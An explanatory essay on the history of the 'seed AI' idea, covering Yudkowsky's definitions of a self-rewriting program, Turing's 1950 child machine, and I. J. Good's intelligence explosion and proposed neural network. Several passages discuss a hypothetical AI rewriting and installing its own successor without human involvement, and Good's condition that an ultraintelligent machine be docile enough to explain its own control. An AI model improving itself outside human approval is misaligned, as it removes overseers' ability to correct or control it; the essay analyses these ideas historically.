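# Seed AI: the idea that superintelligence would start as a small program that rewrites itself

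## What a seed AI was supposed to be

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts out less able than humans, rewrites itself to become more able, and repeats the process until it surpasses them. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had already used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that would follow once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky added a starting point, a single program that people could deliberately write and set running.

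The idea dates from 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), then about half finished, on a mailing list. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". He credited the philosopher Max More with provoking it. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead directly to something drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of a self-improving program that were relevant to this question, and decided that the list needed its own page.

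Yudkowsky (1999) gave his plainest definition a little later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, which laid out a route to the "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan was to build a seed AI, "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself", which would then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. In a mailing-list reply that November, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term and defined it more precisely. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It keeps doing so until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes smart enough to create nanotechnology. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) allowed that researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms in software, might have come up with the same phrase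 and meant something else by it. A rewritten version of the original document, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), followed in May 2000, and Yudkowsky's notice for it still required a seed AI to understand its own code and rewrite it.

Later definitions are stricter about human involvement. The entry for the term on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that rewrites its code "without human intervention". His short definitions of 1999 don't include that condition. A program that rewrites itself while engineers approve each change could meet the 1999 definitions but would not meet the LessWrong one.

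### What there is to rewrite

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read and edit. A program called a compiler translates this text into machine code, the only form a processor can run. Machine code consists of numbers that each stand for one elementary operation. A compiler can also translate its own source code. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan relied on an AI that could read machine code as easily as source code, so that it could read every part of its own program.

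Much of modern AI works differently. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic: each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum. A large network has many billions of weights, which are set by a separate program, the training code, rather than written by hand. The training code shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. This process is called training. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a network or to run it afterwards.

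A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text. A model that does this well enough can also write essays and computer programs. On its own it only turns text into more text, so engineers wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it prompts, tools and memory. A scaffold for programming might give the model a file and a bug report, run tests on the code it writes, and return the error messages so it can try again.

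"Rewriting itself" is ambiguous for a system built on a trained network. The system could edit its scaffold, which is readable text, or edit the training code and produce a new network. It could also alter the weights directly, but they are numbers with no comments or variable names. The code that runs a trained network can be a few hundred lines long, and someone who had read all of it would still know almost nothing about what the network can do, because the abilities are in the weights. Yudkowsky's early definitions emphasized source code, which fits a program whose abilities can be understood by reading it.

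### One turn of the cycle

An example of a seed AI would be a program that solves design problems by search. It generates candidate designs, scores each one, keeps the best and varies them. It searches for improvements to its own code in the same way, with code changes as the candidates.

The program begins by reading the source code of its own search routine and timing each step. It finds that it spends most of its time scoring candidates it has already scored. It then proposes keeping every score in a table and checking the table first. It tests the old routine and the new one on a thousand problems with known answers, and the new one gives the same answers in half the time. To install the change, it compiles the new version, starts it and shuts down the old one.

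The cycle then starts again, and the new version can examine twice as many candidate changes in a night. It may find one that the old version would have taken too long to reach, such as a better rule for dropping hopeless designs early.

This example works for two reasons. First, the change was easy to test, because speed is simple to measure and the answers were known in advance. There is no answer sheet for a change that is supposed to make a program better at reasoning in general, and a flawed test would let a harmful change into the version that judges the next one. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the 2000s, requires a mathematical proof that a rewrite is worthwhile before the program makes it.) Second, the program improved the part of itself that looks for improvements. If it had only sped up the routine that prints its results, the next round of self-improvement would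 have gone no better than the last.

### Learning, self-modification, recursive self-improvement

A spam filter learns by adjusting numbers inside it whenever a user marks a message as junk, so that it sorts later messages better, but the procedure for adjusting them stays as its programmers wrote it. Self-modification means that a program changes its own instructions, though not necessarily for the better. Some computer viruses, for example, scramble their own code with every copy only to escape detection.

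A program can also make real improvements to itself and then stop improving. If a compiler that produces fast machine code compiles its own source, the result is a faster compiler. Compiling the same source again with the faster compiler produces the same program, because its optimization methods haven't changed. Yudkowsky recognized this limit. His 1999 plan included a stage at which an AI would optimize its own source code. He expected this to produce "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but thought a wholly new design would require something creative as well.

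Self-improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between a growing capacity to improve and better performance at a task. The glossary in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) also lists self-improvement and recursive self-improvement as separate aims of a seed AI's designers, with self-understanding ahead of both. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveyed the types of self-improving software and proposed definitions for the recursive kind.

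A seed AI is only one way to get recursion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation, in which AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure each do part of the work and no program rewrites itself. The process is recursive if the improvements from one round add to the capacity for making the next, which a rising share of AI in the work does not establish by itself. Evidence of a recursive loop in a present-day laboratory with thousands of people would therefore not be evidence for a seed AI.

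### Four meanings of "small"

People who describe a seed AI as small may mean that its program is short, its starting ability is low, its hardware is modest, or its builders are few. A program can be short and have a single author but still need enormous hardware and have great ability. For example, one student could write a few pages of code that would play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but no existing computer could finish the calculation.

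Yudkowsky's own early seed AI was nearly the opposite. It had low starting ability and, as he first described it, none of the other three.

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for a tremendous amount of original coding and design, not a short program. It rejected the hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the reason: "primitive does not mean architecturally simple". He thought a mind needs many specialized, interdependent parts, as a body needs a heart and lungs. Every part could be crude at first, and the whole might amount to "a complete but imbecilic mind", but the parts had to be there.

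About an hour after the 1998 announcement, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, guessed that even a crude and almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of the human brain, because its programmers would be imitating something they did not understand. He argued that if such a program ever learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old intelligence would fit into 1% of the machine, leaving the other 99% free for something better. He also considered the opposite case, in which human programmers turn out to be more efficient than evolution and a tenth of the brain's power is enough. That seed AI would have no spare computing power to expand into and might stay at the human level for years. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how little anyone knew about the hardware a seed AI would need.

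In 1999, Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need many builders. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, he told a correspondent who asked about progress that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the backing of the computing community. In his plan from the same year, he wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so an industry would have to build it, with small teams writing only the core.

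The idea that a small team would design the seed AI came later. Some time after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood the problem better, which might reduce the resources required, and he kept the industrial plan as a fallback. He had not built a seed AI in the meantime, so his lower estimate of the work was based on theory. The familiar image of a handful of people writing the decisive program is based on that revision.

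### Five assumptions

The full scenario, in which a small group starts a modest program that surpasses human ability on its own, requires five things to be true.

1. The starting program is modest. Its builders must be able to reach the starting point without first solving human-level intelligence, or the seed saves them nothing. How modest it could be was unsettled even for Yudkowsky. In 2001 he contrasted the forecaster's cautious assumption, that takeoff requires nearly human intelligence, with the one he wanted safety designers to plan for, that self-modifying systems with no general intelligence could begin the build-up.

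2. The program can understand itself. When a correspondent asked in 1999 what "understand" was supposed to mean for a program, Yudkowsky pointed him to a four-step scheme: represent a thing, notice simple relations in it, understand what it is for, and invent a new one to serve a given goal. Some kinds of program may resist this more than others. LessWrong's older entry on seed AI already warned that neural networks might have a much harder time improving themselves than a program built for the purpose.

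3. The gains compound. Yudkowsky did not predict a smooth climb. He expected a long bottleneck while the program could not yet grasp its own architecture, and then a "sharp snap upwards" that would carry it quickly past the human level. If each gain instead makes the next one harder to find by more than it helps, the curve flattens, as it does for the compiler.

4. Available hardware suffices. The 1999 plan lists three possibilities for the final run: the machines in the institute's basement are enough, or a few days on a rented supercomputer will do for a couple of million dollars, or nothing adequate exists yet. In the last case the team goes back to research and waits for a better computer, and a clever program does not by itself produce an explosion.

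5. A small group can write it. The other four could all be true without this one. There would still be a self-improving machine at the end, but an industry would have built it, as Yudkowsky himself expected in 1999.

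## Turing's plan to build a simple machine and teach it

Nearly fifty years before Yudkowsky proposed a seed AI, the British mathematician Alan Turing was looking for a way to avoid writing an adult mind by hand. Turing (1950) described his plan in the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it until it reached adult ability. Like a seed AI, the child machine would start out simple, but it would depend on people to teach it and choose the changes to its design.

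### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing thought the main obstacle was programming. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he leaned towards the low end. He suspected that most of this storage held visual impressions and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game well, at any rate against a blind opponent. That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wasn't worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

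He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and from this he estimated that about sixty workers could finish the job in fifty years. He left the multiplication to the reader:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The estimate of sixty workers assumes that nobody takes a day off. At 250 working days a year, the job needs eighty. Turing also assumed that nothing went into the waste-paper basket, which means the workers make no mistakes. And the estimate treats the entire store as text that somebody has to write. Still, sixty people is not a huge workforce, and Turing didn't claim that direct programming was impossible, only that a "more expeditious method" seemed desirable.

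Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. As a shortcut, programmers could write the initial state and let teaching supply much of the rest. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." For his purposes, mechanism and writing were almost the same thing. A computer keeps its instructions and its data in one store, so a lesson that changes the store can change the instructions, as a programmer would.

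How much labour this saves depends on the size of the child program, for which Turing gave no figure. At his pace, six people could write it in under five years if it took up a hundredth of the 10^9 digits, but sixty people would need twenty-five years if it took up half.

### Rewards, orders and variants

The simplest teaching method Turing considered was reward and punishment. The builder designs the machine so that a punishment signal makes it less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing noted that defining reward and punishment this way does not assume the machine has feelings.

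Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. A pupil taught only this way cannot receive more bits of information than the total number of rewards and punishments. Turing's example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess. His storage figure for the machine was 10^9 binary digits, which would take almost thirty-two years to fill at one signal a second, day and night.

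He therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel. Rewards and punishments would first teach the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and the teacher would then use that language for most of the lessons. In one version Turing described, the programmers build in a complete system of logical inference. The machine's memory holds statements labelled by status, such as well-established facts, conjectures and things an authority has said. If the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. It already holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true, so it infers that "do your homework" is well established. The machine is built to carry out any order with that status, so it starts the homework.

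Turing did not decide between this version and a much simpler machine, and later readers have claimed him as a supporter of each. Muggleton (2012), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, presented the paper as a fifty-year research programme for machine learning based on logic. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) traced today's neural networks back to Turing's work of 1948.

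Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, while natural mutations are random.

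Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, points out that the experimenter selects for the ability to learn, whereas natural selection favours survival. Each machine the experimenter keeps should therefore be a better learner than the last. But the process isn't recursive, because a person still has to think of the next variant, and the machine's improvement doesn't make that person a better designer. It could also be slow. If an education takes twenty years, an experimenter who waits for the final result will see two or three in a career, so in practice they would have to judge machines on early progress.

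### The machine Turing had already taught

Turing reported in 1950 that he had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He gave no details. Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as one from "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in summer 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Copeland wrote more cautiously in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper that this was "probably" the experiment Turing meant.

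The 1948 report called the design a P-type machine. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states, and a table gives the action it performs in each state, together with a digit, 0 or 1, that determines which state comes next. At the start much of the table is missing. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version with five states:

| State | Digit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | A |
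| 2 | 0, permanent | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | none yet | A |
| 5 | 1, permanent | B |

To find its next state, the machine doubles the number of its present state, adds the digit, divides by 5 and takes the remainder. Suppose it starts in state 2. It performs action B and moves to state 4, where it performs action A. State 4 has no digit, so the machine picks one at random, say 0, and enters it as tentative. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the machine moves to state 3. There it performs B again, and state 3's tentative digit, 1, sends it back to state 2. It will now repeat the sequence B, A, B.

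The trainer can apply two signals, pleasure and pain. Pleasure makes every tentative digit in the table permanent, so a trainer who wanted this sequence would apply it now. Pain erases every tentative digit, and the machine has to pick new ones when it next reaches those states. The trainer can't aim either signal at a single digit, so pain erases good guesses along with bad ones.

Turing worked through the training on paper. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, the only electronic computer that could store its own program when he wrote the report was a tiny prototype at Manchester. He gave his paper machine an external memory and managed to train it into a universal machine, one that can in principle run any program. But the training demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer, and Turing found the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike teaching a child.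 The experiment showed that pleasure and pain signals could complete a half-empty table, but not that teaching saved any labour, since it required a skilled trainer in place of a skilled programmer.

In the 1948 report, Turing also suggested automating the training. He wanted to program definite "teaching policies" into a computer along with the machine being taught, let them run for a good while, and then check on progress like an "inspector of schools". He never did this; by the time he had access to a real computer, at Manchester, he had turned to modelling biological growth. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute the later success of automatic training to weights, or some equivalent, which a training program can adjust by small amounts. Turing seems not to have considered them.

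### How a machine can change its own rules

Turing pointed out that a learning machine seems to involve a contradiction. Learning is supposed to change the machine's rules of operation, but those rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. They would then already cover everything the machine does after learning, and would never change.

Turing accepted that the machine's rules of operation stay fixed. The rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws change while the procedure for making them stays the same. In the P-type machine, the arithmetic that picks the next state and the effects of pleasure and pain never change, but the digits in the table do, and the machine's behaviour changes with them.

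Some of the changeable rules could affect the machine's own reasoning. A logical system permits a huge number of valid steps at every point, and Turing thought that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The machine could therefore have rules about which steps to prefer, such as a rule to stop using a method once another has proved quicker. The teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might produce others by generalizing from experience. Finding better rules would also help the machine find the next ones, so this part of the plan comes close to recursive self-improvement.

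The taught machine can change much less of itself than a seed AI could, however. It can reorder its steps of inference, but its inference system and learning mechanism stay as the programmers built them. A seed AI would rewrite those too, leaving only the processor's rules fixed.

Turing came closer to that idea earlier in the paper, when he answered the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a computer could help write its own programs and could modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He expected this in the near future, but he didn't make this ability a step in his plan for the child machine.

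### What the teacher would not know

Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He expected this ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine built to a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he noted that a programmer struggles to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

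He had a small demonstration of how little an observer can learn from outside. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. It used only 1,000 units of storage, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. That program was opaque only to people who couldn't read it, though, since Turing had written it himself. Nobody writes the contents of a taught machine's store line by line, so its teacher may have no readable version to consult. (Engineers who train neural networks today have the same difficulty, and so might a network that tried to understand itself.)

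In a talk from about 1951, Turing proposed that a machine be taught by a competent schoolmaster who had no detailed knowledge of its workings. This was a safeguard against arranging the machine's experiences to build up a structure somebody had planned in advance, which Turing considered cheating. A mechanic could repair the machine or return it to an earlier state but could not take part in the teaching.

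### A short program and a long education

One objection to the notebook comparison is that a child's brain may be far from empty. Evolution had a very long time to equip it, and a newborn may inherit much of what makes later learning possible. Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain* defends Turing by arguing that DNA can't store enough information to specify the position and connections of every nerve cell. That limit rules out a complete wiring diagram, but the brain may still not start out blank, because short instructions can produce a lot of structure. For example, a few lines of code can draw a thousand rooms, each with its door in the right place.

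Turing hedged this claim. He wrote that the child's brain is "presumably" like a notebook and called its lack of mechanism a hope. In 1948 he had made the claim only for the infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. His version with built-in logic also starts with a good deal of structure that the pupil doesn't have to learn. If the objection is right, the plan still stands, but the builders have to write a larger first program.

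A bigger difficulty is that a short program can still be hard to find. Turing claimed in his 1948 report that a large enough network of simple, randomly connected units could do any required job once a trainer had set its switches suitably. Copeland and Proudfoot found that the network as Turing defined it could not compute some elementary functions, such as "one or the other but not both", though doubling a component in each connection easily fixed this. But Turing had no general procedure for setting the switches, and he regarded finding one as a central problem. A simple machine might be enough with the right learning procedure, but nobody knew that procedure in 1950.

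Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. In his 1948 report, he estimated that a person's formative contact with other people lasts twenty years or more. One full-time teacher for twenty years is 20 worker-years, against 3,000 for the sixty programmers. The builders would also need to teach only one machine, since they could copy its store once its education was finished. But the machine's thousandfold advantage in speed wouldn't shorten the teaching much, because the machine would have to wait for its human teacher to speak.

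A small group could perhaps write Turing's child program, but only because a whole society, through the teacher, would supply what the program lacked. Sterrett points to Turing's remark in 1948 that a person isolated from other people develops no intellectual power. Turing imagined a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation, and saw little reason to think it would be better off unless it lived among wolves that could already speak and pass on what they knew. He also held that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques, with each individual adding only a few discoveries. Sterrett finds a similar reliance on people in NELL, a program that began learning from millions of web pages in 2010 and still needed human guidance at various points.

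Teaching of this kind leads to an adult human level, and the plan has no stage at which the machine surpasses its teachers. Turing suggested that most human minds are like an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea put into one produces on average less than one further idea and the chain dies out. In the few minds above critical size, one idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" too, but warned that the comparison was not meant as a convincing argument. It also concerned ideas multiplying inside a mind, which need not improve the mind's design. In a radio broadcast the following year, he asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do.

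## The large neural network that Good proposed

Turing's plan had no stage at which the child machine surpassed its teachers. One was added by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Good's curriculum vitae (2004) lists a few weeks of consulting for IBM in 1958 and 1959, on information retrieval and the Perceptron, an early neural network. Neural networks and information retrieval take up a large part of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper in which he predicted an "intelligence explosion".

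The prediction fills one paragraph in a paper of more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is about how a brain recalls a fact or understands a sentence, and how a machine might do the same. Good had in mind a vast and expensive machine. He expected it to design other machines, but he never proposed that it rewrite its own program.

### The explosion argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion and leave people far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

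Good's argument is simple, but he defended some of its premises and only asserted others, so it isn't the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo called it.

Good argued at length that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century. He spent most of the paper trying to make this plausible by explaining memory and meaning as physical processes that a machine could copy. He speculated openly and did not give a detailed design.

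Good stated, without arguing for it, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Few people would dispute this, but design also takes experiments. He expected engineers to find the right settings for the first machine through successive rounds of theory and trial. A cleverer designer might need fewer trials for the second machine, but would still have to wait for them to finish.

Good also didn't show that the first machine could improve on its own design. It could if it designed better than the people who built it, but his definition compares it with only one person at a time. He expected the first machine to be a huge project, and a machine that designs better than any one engineer might not design better than all of them working together. Good (1962) partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* by saying that machines could link up and act as a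 single machine, while human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow.

Good gave no argument for the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good's argument requires, but none reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this. In 1962 Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that it had none, but gave no reasons. He suggested that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

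By 1965, Good had been making this prediction for several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine is "good enough" it can design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In 1962 he still meant an explosion in science, and a note to his essay from that year defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before. In the 1965 paper, he predicted an explosion of intelligence instead.

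The docility condition is also weak. People can trust a machine to explain how to control it only if it is already cooperative, so they need some control over it before they ask. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but his 1965 paper contains no method for doing this.

### Ultraintelligence at double the cost

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

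Good gave no calculation for the factor of two, but it probably rests on the reasoning in his 1962 essay. He argued there that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He therefore thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton, or better, could then be built for a small percentage more. In 1965 he said instead that most of the struggle would be to match an ape.

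This is a fair argument that Newton's brain was not much harder to make than anybody else's. It is weaker evidence about a machine that far surpasses Newton, because evolution never made such a mind. Good noted that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons, or nerve cells, as a human brain, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. But whales could equally be evidence that extra neurons are not enough.

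In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered a related objection, that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He preferred other explanations of why human brains stopped growing. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. These limits would still allow a machine to have a larger brain, because it would not have to carry that brain on a neck.

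### A brain connected by radio

Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain an artificial neural network, and he supported this by comparing the brain with computers. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect each other. Computers would probably become about a million times as fast as the brain, but they did one thing at a time, while the brain does an enormous number of things at once.

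Speed alone might not be enough. At a thousand synapses per neuron, the cortex has roughly five trillion synapses. If a component a million times faster than a neuron can do the work of a million synapses in turn, the machine still needs about five million such components working together. Good also guessed "millions of units", and he called such a machine "ultraparallel". He admitted that this design might not be essential, since neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity making up for this, which a machine with reliable parts would not have to do.

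The network needed a huge number of connections that could change as it learned. Good suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the width of the machine. Two nearby neurons would be connected if they were tuned to the same or similar frequencies, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the connection. Rewarding the machine would improve the tuning, so new connections could form without new wiring.

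An ordinary computer would work closely with the network and handle calculations that could be reduced to exact rules. The machine would also have a large but fairly slow information store costing millions of dollars. Good thought these would add little to the total cost. A present-day language model with a scaffold has a similar division of labour, although its network runs on digital chips and does not use radios.

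Good wanted the machine to be something of a robot, with a field of vision, a sense of touch and artificial limbs, because a person would do much of the teaching and would find it easier to teach something that acted in the world. Teaching would rely partly on reward and punishment, as with Turing's child machine. Good's model was a baby learning to talk. He supposed that the brain rewards a baby when it makes a sound that matches one it has recently heard, and that its parents' attention rewards it again. The baby learns words together with the objects and activities that accompany them. The machine needed ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn quickly from it.

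### How one thought leads to the next

Good adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies to describe how the network would work. In this theory, a cell assembly is a large group of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second and act as a unit. A word or familiar phrase often has its own assembly, and so does what Hebb called a "single element of consciousness". An active assembly suppresses the others. A sentence that takes ten seconds to say corresponds to about twenty assemblies in a row.

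Good added subassemblies, which are smaller, more tightly connected groups inside an assembly. They typically stay active for about ten seconds after the whole assembly has broken up, and are what remains of recent thoughts. The next assembly to become active depends on these subassemblies, the currently active assembly, and sensory input.

The digits of pi, which begin 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, show why the remains matter. Suppose each digit has one assembly and a person reciting them can use only the latest digit. The first 1 should lead to 4 and the second to 5, but the person can't tell the two cases apart. They can if a subassembly from the digit before the 1 is still active, because 3 then 1 leads to 4, and 4 then 1 leads to 5. Good applied the same reasoning to the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits. If no run of six digits repeats in that stretch, the remains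 of the last six always determine the next one. The subassemblies must die out after different lengths of time so that they also record the order of the digits.

Ordinary recall works in the same way, with clues in place of digits. Each clue leaves subassemblies active, and the assembly that shares the most with them tends to come next. Suppose a person is trying to remember a name, and the right name shares 5 units of active subassemblies with the first clue and 4 with the second, including 2 units common to both clues. Good's formula counts the overlap once, so the total is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. A wrong name that shares 6 units with the first clue and none with the second totals only 6, so it is less likely to be recalled even though it fits the first clue better.

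This requires assemblies to overlap, and Good estimated by how much. He compared the cortex to a punched card on which each index term has its own set of holes. A card can hold the greatest variety of patterns when about half its possible holes are punched. For twenty terms, each term should use a fraction *f* of the positions such that

(1 − *f*)^20 ≈ 1/2

which gives *f* ≈ 0.034, or about a thirtieth. Good chose twenty because the game of Twenty Questions is reasonably fair, and he said that the result was not much better than a guess.

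On this estimate, an assembly has about 170 million of the cortex's five billion neurons. Two unrelated assemblies share about a thirtieth of a thirtieth of the cortex's neurons, or 5.6 million. Six share about seven neurons, and seven share less than one on average. The network could therefore store interactions among up to about six ideas. Good didn't think this limit mattered much, since statisticians can usually ignore more complicated interactions.

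The network's design mattered as well as its size. The psychologist P. M. Milner pointed out that nothing in Hebb's original theory would stop an assembly from spreading until it filled the whole cortex, so there could be only one. To prevent this, Milner assumed that neurons tend to suppress their neighbours. Good added a central control, based on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's suggestion that an older region deep in the brain governs the cortex. In Good's version, this region sends out more suppressing signals as the cortex becomes more active, and stimulates the cortex when it is too quiet.

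### A learning rule based on small chances

The network would learn by changing the strengths of its artificial synapses, which correspond to the weights of a modern neural network. Good proposed that each synapse have a fixed set of possible strengths. A synapse's strength would have a small probability of rising one step whenever the synapse helps to activate or suppress a neuron, and of falling one step when the synapse goes unused for a certain time. Strong synapses would be less likely to strengthen, and more likely to weaken, than weak ones.

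Suppose 1,000 synapses link the word "milk" with the taste of milk. Each can have a strength from 0 to 4, and all start at 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a synapse of any strength has a 1% chance of strengthening with each use and a 0.2% chance of weakening with each idle hour.

| | Expected steps | Average strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2.0 |
| 50 uses | 500 up | 2.5 |
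| 100 idle hours | 200 down | 2.3 |

A synapse is stronger after fifty uses, but partly weakens over a hundred idle hours. What the network learns is stored across many synapses, so it survives the loss of some of them.

If every synapse moved up at every use, all 1,000 would reach the maximum after two uses, and the network couldn't distinguish a word that had occurred twice from one that had occurred a thousand times. Good said the probabilities should be small because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. The downward steps also keep the synapses from all drifting to maximum strength.

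Under this rule, a synapse counts as successful if it helps to activate or suppress a neuron, whether or not the machine then does what its teacher wants. Good said that rewards and punishments would guide the learning, but he didn't work out how a reward for a correct sentence would reach the synapses responsible for it. Working that out is a large part of the problem of training a network with trillions of synapses.

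### What a statement means to the machine

Good thought that a machine had to work with meanings because this would require fewer links. Suppose people can express every proposition in a hundred ways, and the machine stores each wording separately. To link two propositions, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings, but only one link if it stored their meanings.

He proposed to represent the meaning of a statement by its effect on the next thought. For each possible next thought, the machine's designer would compare two probabilities: that the thought comes next when the listener has heard the statement from someone trustworthy, and that it comes next when the listener has heard that the statement is false. The logarithm of their ratio is one entry in the meaning:

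log [ P(thought, if told the statement) / P(thought, if told it is false) ]

For example, a traveller who hears the statement "the last ferry has gone" might have a 40% chance of thinking next of a hotel, compared with 10% if told that the statement is false. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. The denial of the statement gets −2. The statement's full meaning consists of such numbers for every next thought in every context.

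Good compared the statement with its denial because a comparison with silence would depend on what the listener already knew. A traveller who has watched the ferry leave is already 40% likely to think of a hotel, and hearing the news doesn't change that. Compared with silence, the statement would score zero for that traveller, although it means the same as before. Good used the comparison with silence to measure a statement's effectiveness.

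He didn't expect anyone to enter these numbers by hand. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs of words alone, and many useful links never occur in a learner's experience. Someone who knows that "bus" goes with "fare" can infer that "ferry" does too, without having seen "ferry" and "fare" together, because "bus" and "ferry" appear in similar contexts. Good hoped that the network would form such groups by itself and learn semantics much as a child does. Its builders could then leave most problems of meaning unsolved if they chose the right settings for the network, but Good had no procedure for finding those settings.

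### A machine worth a million Keyneses

Good put the cost of simulating all the neurons of a brain, "and of a whole man", at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars for each of ten billion artificial neurons. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

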